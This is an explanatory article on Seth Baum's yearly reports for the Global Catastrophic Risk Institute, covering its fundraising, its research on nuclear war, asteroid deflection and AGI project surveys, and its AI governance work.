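# Seth Baum's yearly reports on the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute

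## GCRI and the form of its yearly reports

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a small, nonpartisan think tank in the United States. Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded it in 2011 to study the gravest dangers facing humanity and find practical ways to reduce them. Baum is its executive director, and in December 2018 he began publishing a report near the end of each year on the institute's work. Most of the reports also set out plans for the following year and ask for money. In order, they describe an appeal for $1.5 million, some years of modest growth, and a reduction to a staff of one.

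GCRI uses "global catastrophic risk" to mean the risk of events that could seriously harm or destroy human civilisation worldwide, such as nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts and advanced AI. Many writers in the field prefer "existential risk", which usually means human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. GCRI's term appears broader because it can include catastrophes that leave many survivors, but the difference is smaller in practice. In *I am Seth Baum, AMA!*, Baum (2015) told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), a public discussion site for people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, that GCRI concentrated on catastrophes that could cause major permanent harm. The definition affects borderline cases such as the COVID-19 pandemic, which GCRI (2020) called a global catastrophe "by some definitions" but which would probably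 not count if the harm had to be permanent.

Baum and Barrett met through the Society for Risk Analysis, the main academic and professional society for the study of risk. Baum recalled in *Tony Barrett Moves to Senior Advisor* that the idea for an institute came out of a conversation at the society's 2010 annual meeting. They brought methods from risk and decision analysis, which estimates how likely and how harmful events are and compares possible actions on that basis. Governments and companies mostly apply these methods to smaller dangers. When a forum user asked in 2015 why he had not joined an existing institute, Baum answered that he and Barrett saw none able to cover all the catastrophic risks with those methods. He said that the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford was more philosophical than GCRI, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did technical AI research, which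 GCRI did not. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, whose postdoctoral researchers had not yet arrived, seemed to him the most similar.

GCRI has never had a central office. This keeps costs down and lets it work with people wherever they live, which GCRI considers a particular advantage with senior researchers, who are often unwilling to move. GCRI is a project of Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, a US charity that acts as its fiscal sponsor. The sponsor handles administration, and its charitable status makes donations to GCRI tax-deductible. In GCRI's *2018 Annual Report* (2018), Baum wrote that the sponsor charges 6.5% in overhead and cited this to donors as evidence of thrift.

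### Cross-risk work and the asteroid paper

GCRI regards cross-risk work as its speciality, meaning research on decisions that affect several catastrophic risks at once. These decisions are difficult when they lower one risk but raise another. For example, nuclear power can reduce the risk from climate change but increase the risk of nuclear war. A world government might improve cooperation between countries, but it might also become repressive and impossible to escape.

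In *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection*, Baum (2019) examined at length a single case, in which a nuclear explosion might deflect an asteroid on course for Earth. A programme for doing this would lower the risk of a collision but might raise the risk of nuclear war or other violent conflict. Baum argued that, in terms of risk, the programme is worth having only if it reduces the collision risk by more than it increases the risk of conflict.

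Baum credits nuclear explosives with removing only part of the asteroid risk, because there are other, less controversial ways to deflect asteroids. If governments use those where they can, they need nuclear explosives only for the largest asteroids and those about to hit. Such collisions are very rare and extremely severe. Asteroid risk is perhaps the best measured global catastrophic risk, though even here nobody knows well what a large impact would do to human society.

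The effect on conflict is much harder to assess. Baum considers how a deflection programme would affect nuclear disarmament and the chance of nuclear weapons being used violently. For instance, a government that wants nuclear explosives on hand for asteroids has one more reason not to dismantle them. Even if an analyst knew for certain that arsenals would stay larger as a result, she would still not know whether that was bad. Nuclear weapons make a major war far more destructive, but they may also deter governments from starting one, and GCRI's summary of the paper leaves open which effect is greater.

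The relative size of the two risks also matters. Asteroid risk may be much smaller than the risk from nuclear war, as Baum acknowledged in GCRI's *2019 Annual Report* (2019). If, for illustration, the risk from nuclear war were a thousand times the risk from asteroids, a programme that eliminated asteroid risk would only break even if it also raised the risk of nuclear war by a tenth of one percent, a change too small for anyone to measure.

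Baum therefore reaches no definite conclusion, though he thinks, with low confidence, that nuclear deflection would tend to increase risk overall. When GCRI summarised the paper in its 2019 yearly report, it leaned the other way and wrote that deflection may still bring a net decrease. The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, since the first is a guess at the likelier answer and the second only names a possibility. But a donor who read only the yearly report would have got the wrong impression of Baum's view, which is a reason to treat the short summaries in the reports only as pointers to the research.

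Baum argues that the method is useful even though it cannot establish whether a policy does good or harm, because it provides a framework and a better understanding of the decision. That seems a fair but limited defence. The analysis moves the argument from asteroids, where the numbers are tolerable, to the old dispute about whether nuclear deterrence works. Someone with a firm view on deterrence can use the framework to reach a firmer answer than Baum did. He returned to the subject in GCRI's *Accounting for Violent Conflict Risk in Planetary Defense Decisions*, adding that the two risks are also linked because people can mistake the explosion of an incoming asteroid for an attack.

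### GCRI before the series

Baum's two-hour question-and-answer session on the EA Forum, on the evening of 3 March 2015, gives the best picture of GCRI before the yearly reports began. He was its only full-time worker. A few others did paid part-time work, and volunteers did much of the rest. Many of the volunteers were academics who could count the work as part of their ordinary jobs. GCRI had a small base of regular funding that kept it running, but no money to hire and no physical office.

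Asked for GCRI's most impressive achievement, Baum said he was proudest of its access to decision-makers, above all on nuclear weapons, rather than of any piece of research. GCRI had given talks at Washington think tanks and at the United Nations, where he had been getting to know the diplomats and activists. He thought the private conversations around his talks often did more good than the talks. "Research isn't worth much unless the ideas actually go places," he wrote. He advised others to meet decision-makers, listen to what they are willing and able to do, and build risk reduction into that. This kind of activity is called outreach in the yearly reports.

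Another forum user asked Baum which risks worried him most. Baum said he shied away from ranking them, for three reasons. First, the risks overlap. For example, militaries might use AI in the command of nuclear weapons, and then AI risk and nuclear risk would no longer be separate. Second, people need to rank the actions they can take, and the best available action may concern a smaller risk. An astronomer may do the most good by working on asteroids even though a collision is improbable. Third, the answer depends on the time period. He still gave a partial ranking, in which the biggest risks over the next twelve months were probably nuclear war and pandemics. Over fifty to a hundred years, he added a mix of environmental and technological dangers.

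The second of those reasons was behind GCRI's main project at the time, which Baum called the integrated assessment. It was to be a single study of all the catastrophic risks together that would show where the best opportunities to reduce them lay. Baum had just reorganised the institute around it because he thought GCRI's biggest mistake so far had been to drift into an unfocused mix of projects. He wanted up to about $1 million a year for the assessment, but he already saw that this would be hard to raise because most institutional funders had programmes for only one risk at a time. The 2018 appeal, for $1.5 million over three years, was for half as much per year. By then the name "integrated assessment" had dropped out of GCRI's plans. The nearest thing to it was "cross-risk evaluation & prioritization", one of seven topics on which the institute said it worked.

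### The reports

Baum titled the first report *Summary of 2018-2019 GCRI Accomplishments, Plans, and Fundraising*. In it he looked back over 2018 and forward to 2019. It summarised four longer posts on the GCRI website, which covered the year's accomplishments, plans for research, plans for the organisation, and finances. The next three reports' titles followed the same pattern. GCRI later renamed all four "Annual Report" and noted the old title at the foot of each page.

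| Report | Title at first publication | Written |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | *Summary of 2018-2019 GCRI Accomplishments, Plans, and Fundraising* | December 2018 |
| 2019 | *Summary of 2019-2020 GCRI Accomplishments, Plans, and Fundraising* | late 2019 |
| 2020 | *Summary of 2020-2021 GCRI Accomplishments, Plans, and Fundraising* | late 2020 |
| 2021 | *Summary of 2021-2022 GCRI Accomplishments, Plans, and Fundraising* | late 2021 |
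| 2022 | *2022 Annual Report* | December 2022 |
| 2023 | *2023 Annual Report* | end of 2023 |
| 2024 | *2024 Annual Report* | end of 2024 |

The 2024 report is the last on GCRI's original website. GCRI has since opened a new site and expects to close the old one.

GCRI's yearly reports, as GCRI counts them, start in December 2018. GCRI lists no report for 2017 or any earlier year, and Baum mentioned none in the 2018 report. When he named the previous reports in 2020, 2021 and 2022, he started with 2018. A review of 2017 may exist in some other form, because GCRI had been updating supporters before then through a monthly newsletter and announcements, such as that of its change of direction in early 2015.

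In 2018 Baum put outreach before research and used "mentoring" for what he later called community support. By 2020 he was sorting the year's accomplishments under four headings, which he kept through 2022. Research is a list of publications, each with a short summary. Outreach covers talks, contacts with officials and standards bodies, and work with journalists and the public. Community support covers help for other people and organisations in the field, chiefly through the Advising and Collaboration Program. In this yearly open call, begun in 2019, GCRI offers advice, introductions and joint projects to anyone interested. Organisation development covers hiring, management and fundraising.

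After the accomplishments, the reports give plans for the next year, which Baum arranged under the same four headings from GCRI's *2021 Annual Report* (2021) onwards. The reports then turn to fundraising, where he usually gave the annual budget, the state of the reserves and a request for donations. He expressed the reserves as the date when they would run out without new money. At the end of 2020, for example, GCRI had enough to run until the beginning of 2022.

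GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) departs from this format. It consists of a letter from Baum and a list of outputs under research and community support, with no section on outreach, plans or fundraising. The letter is franker than anything in the earlier reports. In it, Baum took full responsibility for GCRI staying so small and said he had considered closing it.

In all of these reports Baum is describing his own institute, and for most of the series he was writing for people he hoped would fund it. Publications and head counts are easy to check, but outreach is harder because, as GCRI admitted in 2019, much of it happens in private conversations that a public document cannot fully describe. In 2018 Baum warned that the plans covered more work than GCRI could probably do in a year, and that the choice of projects would depend on what funders would support. Three years later GCRI judged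 that its work had largely followed its plans, but that standard is less demanding than it sounds, because the plans left room for whatever work funders chose to fund.

Baum announced the first report on the EA Forum and asked readers there for donations, criticism and leads to funders. The post reached a score of 11 and drew no comments. Baum's 2015 question session had drawn 35, including his own answers, though question sessions, unlike announcements, are meant to collect comments. No forum announcement of any later report is known, but GCRI continued to post there. It published an essay on the corporate governance of AI in 2021, and in GCRI's *2022 Annual Report* (2022) Baum counted two more forum posts, on Ukraine and on climate change, among the year's publications.

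Around the end of 2021, GCRI's *December Newsletter* advertised a second question session with Baum. In a question session on the forum, a reader asked what GCRI's most pressing problems were, and Baum referred them to the 2021 report for more detail. He still called the report by its long title, so GCRI must have renamed the series after that.

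## 2018 and 2019: the attempt to raise $1.5 million

In 2018, GCRI published six research papers and led a large outreach effort to the US Congress, with the equivalent of about one and a half full-time workers and a budget of about $140,000. Baum considered this unusually good value. He argued that GCRI had proved itself and now mainly lacked money, and in December he asked donors for $1.5 million.

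The outreach to Congress concerned AI and national security. GCRI said AI was only starting to be seen as an important security issue, so people who joined the discussion early could influence policy for a long time. It took part in many conversations with senior congressional staff and other policy insiders, and helped other researchers do the same. GCRI reported a "tangible impact", mainly that the conversation now included more concern about unintended harm from AI. It named no bill, hearing or office, so donors who did not know the people involved had to take the result on trust.

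Baum concluded from this work that GCRI and other groups in the field were held back less by a poor understanding of the risks than by the difficulty of turning that understanding into action. He therefore planned to spend a growing share of GCRI's time on outreach and to choose research that would support it. Some of the people in the effective altruism community whom GCRI hoped to persuade thought nearly the opposite.

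### What the money was for

The $1.5 million would pay GCRI's three leaders, Baum, Barrett and Robert de Neufville, for three years and leave a modest sum for further expansion. GCRI would first bring Barrett and de Neufville on full-time. The goal amounted to about $500,000 a year, and GCRI had never raised more than about $200,000 in a single year. It soon received one donation of $250,000, a sixth of the total, to fund Baum and de Neufville's research and outreach on AI during 2019.

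Baum argued for growth partly because of GCRI's own work, which he thought unusual in connecting academic research with practical decisions, and partly because a larger GCRI could help others. Some organisations in the field had reported that they could not find enough capable people, especially senior ones. GCRI would assess many candidates while recruiting and could refer some to other groups. Funders also sometimes asked GCRI to help them judge other projects, but it had a conflict of interest while it was short of money itself.

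These side benefits seem weaker than the main argument. The field is short of senior people, so GCRI may be hiring them away from other organizations, though it could reach some who would not move for a job elsewhere. More money would ease the conflict of interest but not end it, since a larger GCRI would still need donations.

Baum gave two main explanations for why GCRI had raised so little despite its record. The first was that organisations often have to be large to attract the money they need to grow. The second, which he had foreseen in 2015, was that donors almost always gave for specific risks rather than for cross-risk work. Government programmes offered little help because they generally preferred risks they considered more probable and less speculative. GCRI had done better in recent years by emphasising AI and nuclear weapons, and Baum was more hopeful than before because funding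 for the whole field was growing.

The $250,000 donation fits the explanation about single risks, since it paid for work on AI. The chicken-and-egg problem is harder to establish. Small groups may fail to attract money because they are small, or because donors have looked at their work and are not convinced, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

### The papers of 2018

Two of the six papers dealt with the probability and impacts of nuclear war. GCRI believed they contained the most detailed public models of nuclear war risk. In *A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett divide the problem into 14 scenarios. These include a government deciding to strike first, a crisis escalating, and leaders mistaking a false alarm for an attack and launching in response. An analyst can then estimate how often each chain of events begins and how likely it is to end in nuclear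 war. If, for illustration, a serious false alarm reached national leaders once every ten years and one in a hundred led to a launch, false alarms would add one in a thousand to the yearly probability of nuclear war.

To help with such estimates, the paper lists 60 historical incidents that might have led towards nuclear war, but it does not give an overall probability. The incidents are useful evidence of how often dangerous situations arise. They are much weaker evidence of how likely such a situation is to end in war, because none of them did. That probability is the hardest part of the calculation to estimate, and it still depends on judgement.

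*Long-term trajectories of human civilization* considers whether preventing human extinction should take priority over preventing catastrophes that leave survivors. Baum and his many co-authors point out that the answer depends on what happens to the survivors. If they never rebuild an advanced civilisation, most of what humanity could have achieved is lost, as it would be in an extinction. A common argument for putting extinction first is that it ends every future generation, while survivors could rebuild, and even a very slow recovery would be brief compared with millions of years. The paper compares several long-run paths, including one in which civilisation stays much as it is and one in which it spreads into space.

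They conclude that "extinction risks may not be categorically more important than large subextinction risks". Baum explained on the EA Forum that he had written the paper as a statement of consensus and had deliberately toned down its conclusion. He was drawn to the stronger view that the field's usual emphasis on extinction is wrong and that a much wider set of risks may deserve comparable concern, but he had not fully developed this idea, largely for lack of funding. GCRI's case for studying so many risks is stronger if catastrophes short of extinction can do comparable long-term harm.

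Two more papers concerned superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than humans. In one, Baum considered how companies might use scepticism about superintelligence as a political tool. He thought most existing scepticism was honest disagreement, but firms that profit from AI could have a strong motive to encourage doubt in order to avoid regulation, much as tobacco companies encouraged doubt about the harm from smoking. In the other, he surveyed ways to counter misinformation about superintelligence. Because false beliefs are often hard to correct, he placed a high value on preventing them from spreading. This advice was hard to apply because nobody had built a superintelligence, and many of the disputed points had no settled answer that could show a claim to be misinformation.

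The sixth paper used asteroid risk to make a wider point about uncertainty and what it means for decisions.

### What GCRI did in 2019

GCRI published plans for 2019 on seven topics. At the end of the year, it reported that it had focused mainly on AI because its funding had been mainly for AI.

| Topic | Plan for 2019 | Outcome in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Aftermath of global catastrophe | Study how well survivors would fare and how to help them | No work |
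| Artificial intelligence | Find practical ways to reduce AI risks, using social science, risk analysis and some philosophy | Main focus, with a book chapter and discussions with governments and companies |
| Cross-risk evaluation & prioritization | Evaluate decisions that affect several risks, including how donors divide their money | Some work, including the paper on asteroid deflection |
| Nanotechnology | Assess whether it deserves more than the "near-zero" attention it receives | No work |
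| Nuclear war | Take GCRI's existing risk analysis to policymakers and donors | Some work, including talks and a visit to a UN treaty conference |
| Risk & decision analysis | Analyse specific risks and write guidelines for using the methods | Some work, including a short article on the difficulties of the analysis |
| Solutions & strategy | Develop solutions for specific risks and promote practical approaches in the field | Some work |

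The two neglected topics were probably among the hardest to fund. Baum wanted to study nanotechnology because hardly anyone was paying attention to it, but that meant few donors were either. The lack of work on the aftermath of catastrophe weakened GCRI's wider argument more, because *Long-term trajectories* had left open what would happen to survivors, and the planned research would have been the natural next step. Baum wrote in 2019 that even the original paper had had no dedicated funding, and that he had been unable to bring in the specialists who could fill in the empirical details.

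GCRI joined discussions about an international AI panel that France and Canada had proposed, which was later renamed the Global Partnership on AI. GCRI could contribute because it was familiar with a similar body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It also joined discussions about how to get companies to develop AI safely when their financial interests may differ from the public good.

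Only two of GCRI's five publications in 2019 were full research papers. One was the paper on asteroid deflection, mostly finished the year before, and the other was a chapter on what people working on AI could learn from biotechnology, nuclear war, global warming and asteroids. The rest were the short article on risk analysis, a book review in *Science*, and an essay for BBC Future based on *Long-term trajectories*. The BBC had already covered that paper and then invited Baum to write the essay, one of the few cases where public records show how GCRI's research reached a wider audience.

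GCRI's output fell in 2019, although its budget had risen to about $250,000. GCRI explained that many of the papers it had worked on that year were still in peer review, and that de Neufville, in his first full-time year, had needed time to settle in. It had also been writing more slowly for a couple of years to keep the quality high. It now believed that "we may have been too cautious", and thought it could publish faster without lowering its standards. Staff had also spent time on the new Advising and Collaboration Program. One year's count of papers is weak evidence of how much work was done that year, because papers may appear long after the work on them.

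De Neufville was the year's only hire. Baum had also hoped to employ Barrett full-time at the first step, but the money had not yet come. GCRI went into 2020 seeking "up to $1.5 million", after asking for "$1.5 million or more" a year earlier.

### Habryka's doubts and Baum's reply

GCRI had looked for money from the Long-Term Future Fund, among other places. The fund makes grants in the effective altruism community for work on the long-term future. Its remit was broad, so donors' preference for single risks could not easily explain any reluctance to fund GCRI. The fund's announcement, *April 2019* (2019), records that it awarded $875,150 to 21 recipients in that round, from about a hundred applications. GCRI did not mention the fund when it thanked its supporters at the end of the year.

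Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's five voting members, published his feedback to GCRI in the comments on *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019), a post on the EA Forum. He was "quite positive" about the application and explained what would have made him enthusiastic. He stressed that he was speaking only for himself and that policy was not his area.

His main difficulty was not knowing whom GCRI was trying to reach. None of the fund's members had read any of its papers before the application, so he inferred that people like them were not the intended readers. He guessed that GCRI wrote mainly for policymakers, and he was not very keen on approaching them while the field's strategic thinking was at such an early stage. He saw more promise in building research institutions that would recruit very able people to think about the long-term future. He also felt that GCRI's papers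 did not try to resolve what he called "fundamental confusions" about catastrophic risk, which he took to be broad strategic questions and technical problems.

Baum thought the field already understood enough to do much more good through outreach, while Habryka thought it did not yet understand enough to know what to ask of governments. If Habryka was right, GCRI's success in reaching congressional staff was worth much less than Baum believed, and could do harm if the advice was wrong.

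Baum replied on four points, the first of which was audience. He said that GCRI also wrote for effective altruists, risk experts, scholars in neighbouring fields and companies, and that *Long-term trajectories* was largely for the first three groups. *A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War* was aimed at policymakers partly because its sponsor, the Global Challenges Foundation, had wanted that. He said he could have explained this in the application if he had known how much audience would count, and he suggested that the fund let applicants respond during the review.

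Baum observed that people who did not do policy outreach were much less comfortable with it than people who did. Experience may remove needless fears, but people who doubt the value of outreach are also less likely to take it up, so this does not establish who is right. Baum's stronger argument, which directly addresses Habryka's worry, was that much of GCRI's policy work was research, and that policy research is the right investment when nobody is sure what to ask of officials.

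Baum also argued that someone who knew policy should have assessed those parts of the application. He proposed that the fund use outside peer reviewers and offered to be one. He added that reviewers in the sciences appear to favour work in their own fields, which could put an interdisciplinary group like GCRI at a disadvantage. Habryka agreed that interdisciplinary work faces this problem, but said that he was only one of the members who made the decision and that others knew more about policy.

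Baum and Habryka made the most progress on the criticism that GCRI avoided fundamental questions. Baum named three papers that addressed them, including *Long-term trajectories*, and said that GCRI had always wanted to concentrate on such questions but had never received significant funding for them. Habryka replied that he had read two of the three before making his recommendation. He thought they mostly repeated existing work on the same subjects and were harder to read. He preferred *A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War*, which he said had improved his understanding of the world and would remain a useful reference. His rough test of fundamental research was whether it would help the best people at a few leading organisations make better decisions.

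Baum defended *Long-term trajectories*, saying it brought many researchers to a shared position and gave specialists a way into the subject. He responded to Habryka's test by saying GCRI would gladly do research for those organisations if somebody paid for it, and noted that they all had much larger budgets than GCRI.

Habryka's preferences fit poorly with Baum's explanation of GCRI's poor funding. He could favour work on any risk or on all of them together, but the paper he valued most was about one risk, and its sponsor had helped decide its audience. He was least impressed by the broad work GCRI most wanted to do. Baum may well have been right that most donors gave only for single risks, but money without that restriction would not necessarily have gone to GCRI's cross-risk work. However, no member of the fund had read a GCRI paper, which supports Baum's view that small institutes struggle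 to be noticed, even by people who make grants in their own field.

### A more favourable reviewer

A yearly review for donors choosing among organisations working on AI safety was more favourable to GCRI. It compared each group's output with its budget. The reviewer put GCRI's 2017 spending at about $117,000, down from the year before because grants from the US Department of Homeland Security had apparently ended, and called this "shockingly low considering their productivity". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had spent about $1.9 million. The reviewer decided to make a significant donation to each of them, and Baum quoted the phrase about productivity in his 2018 appeal.

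*Long-term trajectories* fared better in the next year's review than it would with Habryka. The reviewer wrote that it had "a strong claim to becoming the default reference for the topic". The review's method suited GCRI, which published many papers, but gave it little credit for the outreach that Baum now thought more important. The reviewer considered outreach too hard to measure and feared that pressing governments to regulate AI before the leading researchers agreed would turn those researchers against safety measures.

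In December 2019, Baum replied to the latest edition, speaking for himself and not for GCRI. He agreed that anyone working on AI policy had to consider how AI researchers would react. But he wrote that much policy sets standards or helps people coordinate, without restricting research. He also thought that voters still paid little attention to AI, which gave expert insiders more room to influence decisions.

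Baum and the reviewer also disagreed about how much money a charity should hold. The reviewer gave less weight to appeals from charities that wanted much more than about 18 months of spending in the bank. GCRI's reserves would last only about a year, but it was seeking $1.5 million to pay three people for three years. Baum worried that the reviewer's rule would drive out senior people, who may have families and mortgages and could earn more elsewhere. Even excellent work does not guarantee the next donation, so they would be taking a risk each time the money ran low. His point is reasonable, particularly for an institute that wanted to hire senior staff, but paying for several years in advance moves some of that risk to the donors, who cannot easily withdraw if the work disappoints them after the first year.

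## 2020 and 2021: growth paid for by work on AI

In 2020 and 2021, GCRI grew as Baum had hoped, though more slowly and mostly with money for work on AI. Its annual budget rose from about $250,000 at the end of 2019 to about $300,000 a year later and about $400,000 at the end of 2021. In the yearly reports, Baum no longer named a target of $1.5 million and just asked for money to keep GCRI running and expand it.

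GCRI (2020) expected COVID-19 to disrupt work, and perhaps donations, for much of 2021, so it decided to rely more on part-time and temporary collaborators and make only a few full-time hires. It had already hired McKenna Fitzgerald as project manager and research assistant, and early in 2021 it hired Andrea Owe, an ethicist and former GCRI intern. With Baum, Barrett and de Neufville, they formed a core team of five, the largest GCRI ever had. De Neufville left that December, and Fitzgerald became deputy director. GCRI's reserves grew roughly in proportion to its budget, so they would still last only about a year.

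GCRI also saw the pandemic as a rare chance to interest people in other catastrophes. Two of its seven publications in 2020 were magazine essays about the failure to prepare for COVID-19. One argued that experts had long known a new coronavirus might spread from animals, but that decision-makers had too little incentive to act before a disaster. Three more publications were about AI. Of the other two, one was about asteroids and violent conflict, and the other was about how to estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe.

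For 2021, GCRI planned more work on AI, risk analysis, and decisions that affect several risks, but all nine of its publications that year were about AI. GCRI said this was because Gordon Irlam had paid for the AI work.

### Irlam's money

Irlam, who has his own charitable foundation, had given the $250,000 for work in 2019. He gave again for 2020, and in *February Newsletter* Baum announced another $200,000 for 2021, about half of that year's budget. At the end of 2021, GCRI received a further $200,000 from him for 2022. Irlam earmarked all these donations for AI. The other main donor was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival. According to the EA Forum page *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute*, the fund had given GCRI nearly $450,000 by June 2022.

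Even without the 2020 gift, these sums come to almost $1.1 million. GCRI received a good part of what it had asked for in 2018, but the money came in instalments, and more than half of it was tied to AI. Yearly funding does little to solve the problem Baum had described, that senior people cannot count on the next donation.

Irlam's reasons put him on Baum's side of the argument with Habryka about outreach. In a statement that GCRI published when it announced the 2021 gift, he wrote that technical research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can think capably across a wide range of subjects, was not enough. Somebody would then have to put the results into practice, which he saw as a matter for policy.

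When GCRI announced Irlam's first donation, it listed six projects that he was funding, including work on the corporate governance of AI, collective action among AI developers, and the tendency of AI ethics to favour humans. In 2021 GCRI published papers on all three of these topics. The two-year delay supports GCRI's explanation in 2019 that its short list of publications that year understated the work in progress. GCRI described several of the projects as extensions of its own earlier research, so Irlam seems to have chosen the field and left GCRI to choose most of the questions. But he did not fund the cross-risk work that GCRI most wanted to do.

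### Counting AGI projects

Irlam's foundation also paid for GCRI to update its survey of the groups trying to build AGI. The original, *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017), had identified 45 projects. Earlier surveys had compared technical designs, but Baum wanted to know who was doing the work, where, and with what attention to safety. The update, *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020), used a wider search.

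Both surveys relied on public information. The researchers went through the field's journal and conference proceedings, earlier surveys and the results of keyword searches. In 2020 they also used Crunchbase, a database of companies; GitHub, a site where programmers share code; and suggestions from readers. They counted a project as active in 2020 if they found any sign of activity since the start of 2018, even an update to its website.

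They then classified each project by institution type, country, size, stated goals, military connections, engagement with safety, and whether it published its code. They called a project "active" on safety if it had dedicated efforts, "moderate" if it only acknowledged the problem, and "dismissive" if it argued that the concerns were mistaken. Many projects had published too little for them to judge.

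Fitzgerald and colleagues found 72 projects, two more than their revised count for 2017. Baum had originally counted 45 that year but missed many, so the team used the new methods to look for other projects that had been active then. Of the 70 in the revised count, 57 were still active in 2020, and another 15 projects had begun since 2017.

| | 2017, first count | 2017, revised count | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
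| Active projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Countries | 30 | 36 | 37 |
| Based at least partly in private companies | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| Based at least partly in academic institutions | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Code openly available | 25 | 32 | 33 |

Most of the apparent rise in private companies came from the better search, and only seven of the 28 extra companies reflect a change between 2017 and 2020. The fall in academic projects was real, and Fitzgerald and colleagues attributed it mainly to project leaders moving on, often to other work in AI.

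Most projects were not active on safety. Nine had identifiable military connections, mostly for basic research, and Fitzgerald and colleagues saw no sign that any government was aggressively pursuing AGI for strategic advantage. Nearly half the projects were in the United States and five were in China. The researchers thought there was considerable room for cooperation on safety because most projects were in the US or allied countries, many had links with one another, and their stated goals overlapped.

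The stated goals are the weakest part of that argument, since two companies that both say they want to help humanity can still compete fiercely. The researchers also recorded only the goals that projects explicitly stated, so they counted a company that promised to benefit humanity as humanitarian. Most companies did not mention profit, but Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledged that many of them might be seeking it anyway.

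The count also treats a project with a handful of staff the same as one more than a hundred times its size. The four largest were OpenAI, Google's DeepMind, and two Swiss-based academic projects to model the brain, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The researchers suggested that policymakers might do best to focus on the larger projects.

That advice has held up better than the overall picture. The team left out groups working only on deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, unless they said they were trying to build AGI. There were too many such groups to examine individually, and experts disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI. Large language models, which are built with deep learning, now dominate the field. OpenAI and Google are two of the leading developers, and a third, Anthropic, did not exist when the team collected its data in 2020. Most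 of the other 70 projects have had little to do with the advances since then, so the count of 72 is now mainly of historical interest.

### Governing companies

The number of companies in the survey gave GCRI another reason to study corporate governance. In its paper on the subject, GCRI and its co-authors considered how managers, workers, investors, business partners, industry groups, charities, the public, the media and governments can influence the way a company develops AI. They concluded that the best results often come when several of these groups act together. For example, employees who object to a project may get further if journalists report their objections and investors begin to worry.

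Baum explained his interest in companies while answering questions on the EA Forum on 17 December 2021. He had worked on climate policy, where some of the world's largest companies also profit from activities that create risk. He thought customers who want safe AI products now might incidentally help make later, more advanced AI safer. But he expected markets to do too little on their own, because the benefits of preventing a catastrophe go to people all over the world and to future generations, who are not the ones paying.

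Asked which areas of AI research were most neglected, he named corporate governance and four others:

- how governance now affects AI in the long run
- detailed proposals that governments and companies could act on
- the ethics of what an advanced AI should be designed to do
- the effect of military AI on global catastrophic risk

Baum admitted that the list closely matched his own research agenda and that this might be a bias, though he also said he tried to work on the most important open questions. His case for the first item was that governments were then setting their first AI policies, which might last a long time.

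GCRI's 2020 paper on "medium-term" AI concerned the same connection. Some researchers focus on today's AI and others on the possibility of AGI. GCRI argued that both groups had neglected the period in between, and that this period could give them common ground. For instance, a regulator set up for today's products might later oversee much more capable ones, though the two groups could still disagree about what it should do first.

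Certification is a more specific proposal. AI developers usually know more about their systems than customers or officials do, and a certificate can show outsiders that a system, company or person has met some standard. GCRI and its co-authors found seven certification programmes, some active and some only proposed, and used research on certification in other fields to consider how AI certification could succeed. They hoped it could eventually cover human-level AI. That would be much harder, because there was no established test for whether such AI was safe.

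De Neufville and Baum's paper on collective action was mainly a guide to existing research, which they thought had drawn too little on what social scientists already knew. They paid particular attention to races, in which every developer might prefer that all of them spend more time on safety, but each fears falling behind if it slows down alone. In the forum session, Baum used the paper to explain why some problems need far more people than others. One successful mission could deflect an asteroid, whereas climate change depends on everyone's combined emissions. He classed AI with asteroid deflection because a single group might find the best safety technique, though getting other developers to adopt it could take many more people.

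### Animals, ecosystems and AI ethics

Owe and Baum argued that AI ethics was too centred on humans, citing phrases such as "AI for people" and "human-compatible AI". If animals and ecosystems matter in their own right, they reasoned, people designing AI should take them into account directly. Leaving them out could be catastrophic with AGI, which might reshape the world around human interests alone. In a later short paper, which GCRI announced at the end of 2021, they suggested names like "AI for the World" or "AI for the Universe".

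The strength of Owe and Baum's argument depends largely on how well human values already protect nonhumans. Most people care to some extent about animals and nature, so an AI that faithfully served human values would probably give them some protection. But people have built factory farms and cleared forests, and an AI that learned its values from human behaviour might do the same on a larger scale. The argument is strongest if designers have only one chance to get an AGI's values right.

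A reader of the forum session doubted that this kind of work was worth doing yet, expecting humanity to develop powerful AI first and decide what to do with it later, when people would be able to make better decisions. Baum replied that by then it could be too late. He accepted that people could wait in some scenarios, including the "long reflection", a proposed period in which humanity would settle its values before doing anything irreversible. But he thought these were only some of the possibilities, and that even in those scenarios the outcome might depend on how people had set things up at the start. He added that ethics also matters for present-day AI, for example in its military and environmental uses.

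Baum's reply shows that some ethical work should come early, but not how much. Designers may need to agree in advance on how to avoid making an AI's values permanent, and leave many harder questions for later. Baum and Owe went further in a paper on sustainability. They argued for sustaining both humans and nonhumans over very long periods, and said that people should try to make the future as good as possible, not merely sustainable, where those aims differ.

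### Two sets of guidelines

GCRI's most practical work on AI in 2021 was with bodies that write guidelines and standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, was developing a framework to help organisations manage AI risks. Barrett, funded by Irlam, began contacting NIST at the start of 2021 to encourage it to deal properly with catastrophic risks.

Barrett's early success brought him more funding, and the project GCRI had helped to start soon drew its support from larger institutions. He continued the work through the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, recommended $210,000 to the Initiative for work on AI safety standards, and a further grant to the Center for related work. Its announcement does not mention Barrett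 or NIST, so the grants may have covered other projects.

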